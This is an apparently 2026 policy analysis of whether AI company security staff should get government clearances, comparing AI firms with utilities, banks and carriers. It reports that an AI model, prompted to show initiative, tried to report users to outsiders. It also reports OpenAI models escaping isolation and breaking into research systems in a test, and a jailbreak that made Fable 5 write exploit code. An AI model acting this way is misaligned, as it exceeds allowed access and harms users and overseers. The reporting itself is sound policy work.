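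Even companies that qualify to build a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified intelligence, can wait a long time to use it. In March 2026, contractors told NISPPAC, a federal advisory committee on industrial security, that they were waiting 12 to 18 months for the government to accredit their facilities because of a backlog at a single organization. The threat that persuaded an AI company to build a SCIF might have passed by then.

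Some contractors avoid the problem with portable kits that let them connect to the Defense Department's Secret-level network from home. Leonard Moss, who represents contractors on the committee, considered home use a security risk and wanted people to use the kits inside company buildings. A kit could save Castellano a trip, but the government would first have to extend the arrangement to a company with no classified contract, and she would then have a connection to a classified military network in her home.

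### When foreign investors matter

An AI company with foreign shareholders can usually get its staff cleared through the DHS program without a foreign ownership review, as long as the staff only attend briefings away from the company's premises.

Adjudicators still consider an applicant's own business and financial interests abroad, so a founder who also owns part of a company in Abu Dhabi may face more questions than a salaried security manager. Officials can also withhold a particular secret from someone whose employer depends on a foreign government's money.

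The full review applies if the company wants a facility clearance, for instance to take on classified contracts or store secret reports in its own building. It would have to fill in the government's foreign interest form, which became much more demanding after a revision about a year before the March 2026 meeting. One question covers contracts, agreements or understandings with any foreign person or company. Jane Dinkel, another contractor representative, complained at the meeting that such questions took months to answer, and that this one seemed to include even an unclassified agreement with a consultant in Costa Rica (NISPPAC, 2026). An AI company that sells its product to thousands of foreign businesses might have to ask the government how much of its customer list to include.

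A company with a facility clearance must have a cleared senior manager, so a company run by a foreign citizen would normally have to give that role to someone else.

### How much of the time a post is covered

Waiting times matter more when people change jobs often. Suppose each person stays in a post for *L* months, the government takes *T* months to clear them, and an official nominates them on their first day. The post then has a cleared holder for this share of the time:

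(*L* − *T*) / *L*

With a wait of eight months and a stay of 36, the share is 28/36, or 78%. If people stay only 18 months, it falls to 10/18, or 56%. The lengths of stay are illustrative, since there seems to be no public figure for how long security staff stay at AI companies. The waits below are real, except for the goal in the last row:

| Waiting time | 36-month stay | 18-month stay |
|---|---|---|
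| Top Secret, late 2017 (533 days) | 51% | 3% |
| Top Secret, reported September 2026 (243 days) | 78% | 56% |
| Secret, reported September 2026 (197 days) | 82% | 64% |
| Government goal for Top Secret (114 days) | 90% | 79% |

At the height of the backlog, an employee who stayed 18 months would have held a Top Secret clearance for about two weeks. At today's speed, the same employee would hold one for ten months, so the reform has made clearances much more practical for companies with high turnover.

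A fast-growing team also has many people who joined too recently to have received a clearance. According to Ma, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence in roughly the first ten months of 2026. If it had hired them at an even pace, and an official had nominated each of them for Top Secret on arrival, only about seven would have been cleared by the end of that period.

### Why a company may need only a few cleared people

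An AI company needs at least one person with a clearance to be there when a warning comes, and it can manage that by clearing two or three people rather than all 33, even with high turnover. If each post is held by a cleared person 56% of the time, and people come and go independently, at least one of two posts will have a cleared person about 80% of the time, and at least one of three about 91%. The odds are worse if the company hires the whole team at once or a rival hires them all away together.

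The company can also hire people who already have clearances, and its former intelligence officers may have them. If eligibility transferred in two days, even a post that each person holds for only 18 months would have a cleared holder almost all of the time. But the people who can be cleared fastest may not know the company's systems. A retired intelligence officer who joined last month would understand the briefing about the planted recruit, but might have to ask Castellano which jobs give access to the weights.

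*Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study for the council that runs the vetting reform, found that confusing and slow vetting can discourage qualified applicants. A contractor's employee may put up with it because the job requires a clearance, but an AI engineer who can do her job without one has less reason to tell the government about her foreign contacts and past drug use, particularly if she expects to leave in a year.

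The company could reduce the delay by asking for nominations before it needs them. An official could have nominated Castellano's deputy before she told her employer she was leaving, provided DHS accepted that she and her deputy both had a need to know. With a few months' overlap, the post might never be without a cleared holder, and the wait would matter much less than finding an official to make the nomination.

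## Where AI companies stand and how they differ from utilities, banks and carriers

The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that AI companies resemble utilities, banks and carriers in the ways that made the clearance programs work. They do share one important feature with those companies, which is that foreign spies target them and the government knows things about the spies that the companies don't. But no single department is responsible for AI companies, and in 2026 AI companies sometimes knew about a danger before the government did. The government also buys AI companies' models and has held back some of those models, which complicates its role as a source of warnings.

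### Who already has a clearance

Some people at AI companies have clearances through government work. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that the national laboratories would use its models and that its researchers with clearances would advise on the nuclear security work. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, which tested in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's models would reveal weapons information. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such a contract can also lead to a facility clearance if it involves classified work.

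A researcher cleared for nuclear work would still need a separate reason to hear about a plan to steal model weights. But if an agency decided that she had one, it could probably brief her much sooner than a colleague who has no clearance.

The companies have also brought in former officials. Paul Nakasone, who once ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board, and the company's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. These people know which official to call and how to ask for a briefing, and some may still be eligible for access to classified information.

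Their companies have threats to ask about. Anthropic told investors that it expected people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states might put pressure on employees after they joined. The fictional plan to plant a recruit at Nina Castellano's company resembles what Anthropic described. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room.

### What the June memorandum offers

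On June 5, 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. Section 4(c) is about protecting the companies that make it. Trump told the Secretary of War (his administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, or by October 3. He listed six kinds of help that they may give. For Castellano's company, these might work as follows:

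| Kind of help | What it might involve | Would her staff need clearances? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | A warning about the planted recruit | For the full report, but not for a tear line |
| Personnel vetting | A check of applicants' past employers against government records | Not if officials only tell her whom to look at again |
| Joint red-team exercises | Officials and staff attack her systems or models to find weaknesses | Only if they use classified methods |
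| Joint security research | Work on protections that no company could develop alone | Depends on the project |
| Data center security | Advice on guards, locks and networks | Mostly not |
| Technical support | Services like those that defense contractors get | Mostly not |

Help with vetting might be the most valuable of these for a company worried about false applicants. If its recruiters could send the FBI a list of finalists for jobs involving model weights, an official who knew about Marrowby Systems could ask for a closer look at one of them without saying why. The agency would still risk tipping off the foreign intelligence service, and an innocent applicant might lose a job over a suspicion that nobody explained. Trump did not define vetting in the memorandum, so it could mean something more modest, such as advice on how to check references.

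The section does not mention clearances. It requires the officials to develop partnerships but says only what these "may include", so the officials decide the contents. It leaves out the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department runs the main program for clearing people without a contract. The four officials named control much of the intelligence that an AI company would want, and the Energy Department can sponsor clearances itself. But they would have to work out with DHS how to use its program. Trump asked the four to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable" and did not put any of them in charge.

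The officials did not have to publish anything by October 3, so a partnership could exist without an announcement. There were certainly private dealings before then. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, though these may have had nothing to do with section 4(c).

Another part of the memorandum affects how useful the intelligence would be to AI companies. Banks and utilities complained that agencies had been watching the wrong hackers. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to foreign AI technology that threatens the United States. This should produce better reports on what Chinese models can do, which would interest an AI company, but those reports would not necessarily identify who is trying to break into that company.

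On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. It set up a clearinghouse through which agencies deal with software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials can usually share technical facts like a flaw in a web browser with people who don't have clearances.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

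A week after the memorandum, the government and Anthropic had a public dispute because they assessed a threat very differently. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's findings reached the government, and on June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026).

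Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

The two sides describe that Friday differently. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, said officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration then acted "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

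*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) includes another version from a source at Anthropic, who said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a national security threat, and offered no further details. That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick's letter had no specifics either and that officials had given only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

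These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides mainly disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic knew roughly what the problem was, since its statement described the technique and argued that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Its later tests supported its view, as every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but it says government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

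On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

A clearance would probably not have prevented the dispute. Amazon, a private company, wrote the report, and Anthropic's staff could read it. The case would be different if officials had another reason they could not discuss. Tom's Hardware mentioned that a Chinese group had reportedly gained access to the model. If secret intelligence about that group influenced the decision, a cleared executive could have heard it on Friday morning, and Anthropic might have withdrawn the models without an order. But the public accounts focus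 on the jailbreak.

Under section 215A, agencies must, where practicable, let a utility's key staff see the classified reasons for an emergency order. Anthropic had no such protection when Lutnick used export control powers, and his letter gave the company no detailed reasons. A similar rule for AI companies would require only one-time read-ins, and it would apply when a company most wanted to know what the government knew.

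### What the companies told the NSA about encryption

In the same year, AI companies gave the government secret information of their own. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models. They had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

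VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. But according to a Reuters report published a day later and reprinted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had been holding back since October, Google's research had almost stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. On December 2 the NSA and technology companies announced that at least one important method of protecting data was weaker than experts had believed.

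The NSA is considering whether people in the AI industry should need clearances to do sensitive work on cryptography. It may also ask to see any significant finding first. The NSA has shown the companies its proposals, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding or who would enforce them.

This would be a very different use of clearances from the one utilities know. Karen Dobbs needs a clearance to hear what the government has found out, while a mathematician at an AI company would need one to keep working on her own discovery. If she were not an American citizen, she might lose access to her own results, a fear that one of Reuters' sources described. The government's legal basis is also unclear. Obama's order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and a proof that a private company's model wrote on the company's own computers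 does not clearly fit.

Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

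Soghoian's objection is strong against a long ban but weaker against a short delay, because a few months might be enough for banks and browser makers to install better encryption before anyone publishes an attack. Restricting the work to fewer people also makes it harder to steal, regardless of what China can discover on its own.

The episode is also the strongest argument so far for giving clearances to a few technical people at AI companies. Suppose a model at Castellano's company finds a weakness in a common encryption method. The company knows how the attack works and how much computing power it would take. The NSA may know which military systems still use the method, and whether a foreign service has already broken it. Each needs the other's information to judge how urgent the problem is, but the NSA can't share its information with a mathematician who has no clearance. An unclassified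 instruction to stop work would protect the secret, but it wouldn't let her suggest a quick repair for the systems at risk.

### Customer, reviewer and source of warnings

A utility gets its warnings about hackers mostly from people who don't enforce its security rules, but AI companies deal with agencies that have several roles at once.

The government is an important customer of AI companies. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Trump went further in section 3(b) of the June memorandum, which requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct against the memorandum's policies.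 One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis describes the clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

A company that lost its contracts this way could also lose its facility clearance. Staff cleared through the DHS program would be less likely to lose their clearances, but they would still need an official willing to invite them to a briefing.

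The clause seems written with this danger in mind. The head of an agency may grant a waiver for up to a year where national security requires it, and sharing threat intelligence is one of the permitted reasons. So the Pentagon could stop buying a company's models and still warn it about spies. But the agency head must report each waiver personally and in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. An official might hesitate to do that for a company the White House was angry with, even if the same foreign intelligence service was attacking both it and its more compliant rivals.

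Section 4(c), by contrast, does not require a contract, so a company that had lost its contracts could still be a "willing" partner under it, at least on paper.

The government also reviews models before the public can use them. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". Trump also told the NSA and other agencies to share threat intelligence with the same companies.

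Suppose Castellano discovers that an employee has copied part of the company's newest model to a private account. She wants to call the NSA at once because it might know whether he works for a foreign intelligence service. But the company is also waiting to hear whether the NSA objects to the model's release, so her chief executive may prefer to investigate for another week first, and the files could reach Beijing in that time.

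The programs for utilities and banks can hide which company has a problem, but there are too few frontier AI companies for that to work well. A clearer rule about what the reviewers may do with a theft report might help more than anonymity.

It would be hard to give the two jobs to different agencies. VandeHei judged that only the NSA has the skills and staff to test the strongest models and to handle a sudden crisis over encryption. So far, the companies have also kept talking to the NSA. They told it about their work on encryption, although they could have expected it to ask them to stop. But it is easier to tell officials about a scientific advance than to admit to a theft, because an advance doesn't embarrass the company.

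After the dispute over Fable, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. Its announcement doesn't mention any government commitment to warn the company about spies.

### The sectors compared

| | Electric utilities | Banks | Telecom carriers | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
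| Department responsible | Energy | Treasury | Homeland Security | None; several share the work |
| Regular meeting with officials | Council of chief executives | Sector council | Presidential committee and joint watch center | Mostly company by company |
| ISAC | E-ISAC | FS-ISAC, since 1999 | Joint center, then their own from 2026 | A 2025 federal plan called for one |
| Security rules | Mandatory for the high-voltage grid | Strong supervision | The FCC repealed its newest rules in 2025 | No comparable federal standards |
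| Number of companies | Thousands | Thousands | A few large ones and many small | A handful |
| What state hackers have wanted | The ability to cause blackouts | Disruption | Calls and records | Models and research |
| Who knew first in a leading case | The government's laboratory | The FBI | Microsoft | The AI companies |

The lack of a responsible department matters most for ordinary warnings. An intelligence report about a threat to an AI company might go to the FBI, the NSA, CISA or the Commerce Department, and each could assume that another had called the company. In June the calls to Amodei involved the National Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce, according to the IAPP. That was enough for a crisis, but none of these officials is responsible for telling Castellano about a suspicious applicant when there is no crisis. Trump has chosen Jay Clayton, the Director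 of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force", which might eventually take on that job.

The lack of a council is easier to fix. There are so few frontier AI companies that an official could meet with all their security chiefs at once, which would be impossible with the country's utilities. The companies are fierce rivals, but banks are too, and they still have a council. Anthropic is already writing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

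The AI industry is further behind on an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead one. People share secrets most readily with people they have known for years, and any center set up since the plan came out would be less than 18 months old.

The lack of regulation may be a bigger obstacle than any missing body. Atkins and Lawson found that partnerships worked better where regulators put more pressure on companies. The government has put a lot of pressure on AI companies over what their models can do, but VandeHei pointed out that the companies secure and police themselves. The June memorandum calls for baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies that use AI, but not for the companies that make it. A bank that ignores a good warning may have to answer to an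 examiner, whereas an AI company mostly answers to itself. AI companies do have a strong commercial reason not to lose a model that was very expensive to train.

The value of a warning also depends on what the attackers want. If hackers black out part of Ohio, Dobbs's utility can restore the power and remove them from its systems. If a spy copies a model's weights, the company can't get them back, so a warning that arrives a day late is nearly useless. This makes early intelligence more valuable to AI companies than to utilities. It also strengthens the case for protections that don't depend on a warning, such as letting very few people copy the weights.

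AI companies resemble the carriers more than the utilities in several respects. A few companies run most of each industry, foreign spies want what is on their systems, and the government first began working with the carriers because it needed their help. The precedent is not very encouraging, since the carriers' close ties to the government did not keep the Salt Typhoon hackers out of their networks.

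## Proposals for clearing AI company staff, and the objections

AI companies were asking for clearances more than a year before the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable. The main proposals since then differ on how many company staff should receive classified information, and some would keep it inside the government.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) asked for "classified and unclassified communication channels", similar to ISACs, between frontier AI companies and the intelligence agencies. The channels would carry warnings about hackers and anything either side noticed about foreigners misusing AI models. Anthropic also wanted faster clearances for people in the industry, but did not say how many people should be cleared, at what level, or who should sponsor them.

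ISACs send out mostly unclassified information, so they are a good model for the unclassified channel. The classified channel would be more like the Treasury's suite, where cleared bank staff can question intelligence analysts.

A week later Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership with the government through a single "front door" overseen by the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would receive "classified threat intelligence" about dangers such as Chinese espionage and the use of their models in cyberattacks. They would also be exempt from state rules on frontier model security, which would take an act of Congress. This exemption would go much further than the legal protections that utilities and banks received, which mostly cover information sharing.

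Lehane separately asked for faster facility clearances, the kind defense contractors get, for AI companies "committed to supporting national security", because the process can take a year or longer. The request was meant to let the companies build custom models for agencies, but once a company was cleared for that work, the government could also warn it about threats more easily.

### RAND: warnings and background checks

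The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the government either clear selected AI company staff or write them tear lines, which are versions of classified reports edited for wider release. It noted that clearances allow deeper collaboration, but cleared staff can tell few colleagues what they learn and need a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information.

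One proposal would first have AI companies say what information they need. One industry expert said that agencies share too much technical data that companies can get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. But some of the industry bodies GAO interviewed had asked for more technical detail, so AI companies may not want the same briefings as utilities.

In RAND's example, an intelligence agency writes a tear line about a campaign of fraudulent emails aimed at AI companies, and one lead agency passes it to the companies. They search their own systems and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names before sharing the results with intelligence analysts, and companies that found something get more details. This resembles CRISP, the utilities' monitoring program, but the AI companies would not have to send the government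 a continuous record of their network traffic.

RAND also suggested that the government vet staff in sensitive jobs. Vetting would help a company find out whether an employee is a spy, even if that employee never sees classified information.

| Method | What the company learns | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | Whether the government trusts the employee | Only for U.S. citizens |
| Background check without a clearance | Risks that investigators found | Needs new legal authority |
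| Search of security databases | Pass or fail | Can flag innocent people and miss spies with no record |

The database search has precedents in other industries. Chemical plants once had to check staff against a terrorism watchlist, and the program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Port workers go through similar checks. In the invented case of security chief Nina Castellano, a search would catch the planted recruit only if his name was already in a database. A background check might do better, since an investigator could look into his supposed three years at Marrowby Systems.

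### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman, who used to run the Defense Department's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, published a more detailed plan in July 2026. She proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and company experts would combine classified intelligence with what the companies see on their own systems. The center would start with biological threats.

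Hersman expects clearances for company staff to remain slow to obtain and open only to U.S. citizens, so the center would rely on a small core of cleared experts. It would give other people one-time access to classified information when they needed it, and share warnings more widely through tear lines, the parts of classified reports written for release at a lower classification. The center would also lower the classification of material on a schedule.

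For example, an intelligence agency might learn that a foreign weapons program is stuck on one step in producing a pathogen. A cleared biologist from an AI company could read the agency's report at the center and test whether the company's model helps with that step. If it did, she could tell the company's engineers which kinds of requests to block without naming the foreign program.

The companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and what their models can do, but not trade secrets or logs that identify users. This would protect customers, but the center couldn't tell whether a person asking about a pathogen was someone the intelligence agencies already suspected. It would need a further step, such as a court order, to identify the person.

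Hersman wants "clear firewalls" to stop agencies from using what companies share to punish them, and legal protection for companies that take part in good faith. Her proposed center would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law, and companies and the government would govern it jointly. She points to the National Counterterrorism Center as a model, partly because it has rules for handling information about Americans.

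Antitrust law and export controls are also obstacles. Rivals that pool information can appear to be colluding, so the center would combine anonymized data itself instead of having companies exchange it. Export controls are harder to deal with because a company that passes on a finding about weapons can face civil or criminal penalties, which makes it safer to say nothing. Congress might have to change the law.

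Hersman's proposed center would resemble the telecom carriers' watch center and the Energy Department's ETAC, where company and government experts also work together. A government manager ran the watch center, but Hersman would give companies a share in governing hers. She left open which agency would house it. The firewall would be harder to maintain if the NSA did, because the NSA also examines unreleased models.

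### Plans that rely less on clearing company staff

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, would give the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central role in sharing information. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino proposed that the office send warnings to federal agencies and industry at suitable classification levels. They also wanted the NSA to extend its existing industry partnerships to offer AI companies voluntary help with detecting threats.

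IAPS's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposed a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts whom the government would clear in advance and could call up in a crisis. It recommended expedited clearances and risk-adjusted standards. The corps would be closer to the military reserves than to anything utilities or banks have, because its purpose is to bring knowledge into the government. If an agency wanted to warn Castellano's company, a reservist who worked there would already have a clearance but would still need a separate reason to hear the warning.

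CSET proposed that government agencies share intelligence and security expertise with AI companies, but did not ask for clearances. It suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, serve as the agencies' point of contact. It also wanted government testers to keep using classified data to check whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. As with CRISP, the government would keep the data and give the company the result.

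The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, was more concerned with what the government doesn't know. CNAS (2025) recommended better channels from AI companies to the government, stronger whistleblower protection, and a plan to require companies to share information if voluntary sharing fails. The closest precedent for such a requirement is the 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents.

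### Bills in Congress

Several bills deal with protecting AI companies, but published accounts do not describe a program to clear the companies' staff. ClearanceJobs reported that a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook" lists clearance decisions among the ways to protect advanced AI and requires the Director of National Intelligence to engage with AI developers. ClearanceJobs expects a surge in demand for cleared AI specialists, but it is a recruitment site for people with clearances.

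Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would have the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The guidance would be unclassified, so any company could use it. Congress.wiki's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* warns that relying on unclassified guidance could leave some companies without important classified details.

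Cybersecurity Dive reported that a House AI bill would renew the 2015 Act on sharing threat information and order an audit of how well companies protect model weights. The House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a pilot program for sharing cyber threat intelligence, but with state and local governments, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*.

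Section 662 probably already lets AI company staff apply for clearances, so a new law would mainly help by naming an agency to nominate them.

### Favoring the largest companies

Critics can object that clearances would go to the companies that already have the most help. OpenAI and Anthropic can hire former intelligence officers, as Constantin reported, and Google already handles classified data. A start-up with 30 employees may have nobody an official would think to nominate. CSET's suggestion could add to the problem. When the Frontier Model Forum asked for more coordination on information sharing, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

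One reply is that spies mostly want the best models, which only a few companies have. That justifies clearing people at those companies first, but officials should set priorities based on the threat rather than the company's size. A small company with an unusually good model for designing viruses might need a warning more than a large one that makes chatbots.

Utilities and banks both had this problem. CRISP and the largest banks' analysis center served big companies first. Smaller companies got some of the benefit through unclassified warnings, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

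The commercial advantage of seeing classified information could matter more for AI companies because they compete more directly. Most utilities don't compete for each other's customers, so a utility gains little commercially from a briefing about hackers. But a classified report on how well a new Chinese model works could help an AI company plan its next product. The government could reduce this advantage by giving every developer an unclassified version at the same time.

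### Keeping dangers from the public

Clearances could also lead companies and officials to privately discuss dangers that other people need to know about. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details of a new process affecting advanced AI were confidential and that lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". If officials persuaded a company to withdraw a model for a secret reason, outside researchers couldn't check whether the reason was sound or whether other models had the same flaw.

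Companies have their own reason to prefer private disclosure, because disclosing problems publicly can draw criticism. CNAS described how Anthropic was criticized for revealing that one of its models, when prompted to show initiative, would often try to report users' serious misconduct to outsiders. In later tests, several other leading models sometimes did the same. With a classified channel, a company could avoid such criticism by telling officials about a problem without publishing it.

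The reply is that some details would help attackers, especially in biology, and that the government can still publish a warning that omits them. CSET accepted that some findings need careful handling, but saw strong reasons to disclose even fairly sensitive ones, because "excessive government secrecy would risk international mistrust and misunderstanding".

Utilities and carriers had different versions of this problem. CRISP participants received early reports on Volt Typhoon, which left other companies with less time to look for the hackers. CISA held back even an unclassified report on weaknesses in carriers' networks.

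AI companies could protect some openness by getting the government to agree, before any briefing, that they may still publish their own discoveries. Such an agreement would be hardest to reach in fields like cryptography, where the NSA is considering whether researchers should need clearances.

### Lifelong limits on publishing

Standard Form 312, the usual nondisclosure agreement for classified information, is binding for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. People with access to compartmented intelligence also sign an agreement to submit any writing that may draw on that intelligence for review before they publish it. These duties continue after the person leaves the company or loses the clearance.

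This could be a serious problem for an AI researcher whose career depends on publishing. She might hear at a briefing that a foreign intelligence service has found a way around a safeguard, and a year later discover the same method in her own experiments. She could find it hard to prove that the briefing hadn't helped her, and might drop the paper to be safe.

The best reply is to clear people who rarely publish. Castellano can do her job without writing papers, and she can give researchers instructions based on a tear line. Some work does need a researcher, such as testing whether a model helps with a secret step in making a weapon. A one-time read-in would expose the researcher to fewer secrets than regular briefings, but the researcher would still have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company could ask for volunteers and have them keep dated records of their own research from before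 the briefing.

Cleared staff at utilities, banks and carriers also sign nondisclosure agreements, but limits on publishing are not among the main complaints about their programs. This offers AI researchers little reassurance, because a bank's security chief seldom needs to publish scientific papers.

### Depending on agencies that judge the products

An AI company that relies on an agency for warnings may hesitate to argue with it about a model, and may hide its own failures. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA help lead the clearinghouse that President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up, according to Legis1. The order also calls for a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and for a voluntary 30-day government review before companies release new models to critical infrastructure partners. If the tests are classified, a company may need cleared staff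 to understand how the government judged its model.

Companies already worry about what officials might do with the information they share. CNAS reported that lawyers had advised one frontier AI company not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and similar dangers, because of the risk of liability and regulation.

Hersman's firewall is meant to solve this problem. It would need limits, because a careless company could otherwise report a serious theft just to stop regulators from using the evidence. The firewall could bar regulators from using the report but let them investigate the same theft independently. Even then, an official who had read the report would remember it when reviewing the company's next model.

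The experience of utilities and banks is somewhat encouraging. NERC separated the E-ISAC from its enforcement staff, and although not every utility trusted the arrangement, companies serving most electricity customers joined CRISP. Bank regulators don't see which flaws CISA's free scans find at each bank. In telecom, the FCC at first refused to sign the nondisclosure agreement for the forum on intrusions, but the forum went ahead.

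However, NERC has no comparable power over products. It can penalize a utility for poor security, but it doesn't decide whether the utility may offer a new service.

### Briefings in place of binding rules

A government that gives AI companies classified briefings may feel less pressure to make them improve their security. The companies may encourage this, since a briefing costs them much less than new locks, guards and computers. Lehane's 2025 proposal explicitly paired threat intelligence for companies with relief from state rules.

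Mitch and colleagues rated how much security four approaches would achieve. They rated government-enforced standards "high" and voluntary collaboration, which includes intelligence sharing, "low". These ratings are judgments based on interviews and seven case studies of security rules in other industries. They don't measure how many thefts each approach would prevent. RAND also warned that enforced rules could be expensive, and that companies might do only the minimum needed to pass.

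The reply is that a company can have both briefings and rules, as large banks and the main electric utilities do. Telecom carriers come closest to what critics fear. Their access to officials did not make up for weak security. The FCC also repealed the rules it had introduced after Salt Typhoon, though there is no sign that the briefings caused the repeal.

OpenAI's position has changed. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says governments should require AI developers to secure the systems they control. The paper describes a test in which OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. A briefing about foreign spies would not have prevented this, because the attack came from OpenAI's own models.

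Congress could reverse Lehane's bargain and offer regular classified briefings only to companies that meet a security standard. That would give companies a reason to improve, but those with the weakest security would be the last to hear about a spy. It would be safer to keep urgent warnings available to every company and make only the regular briefings conditional.
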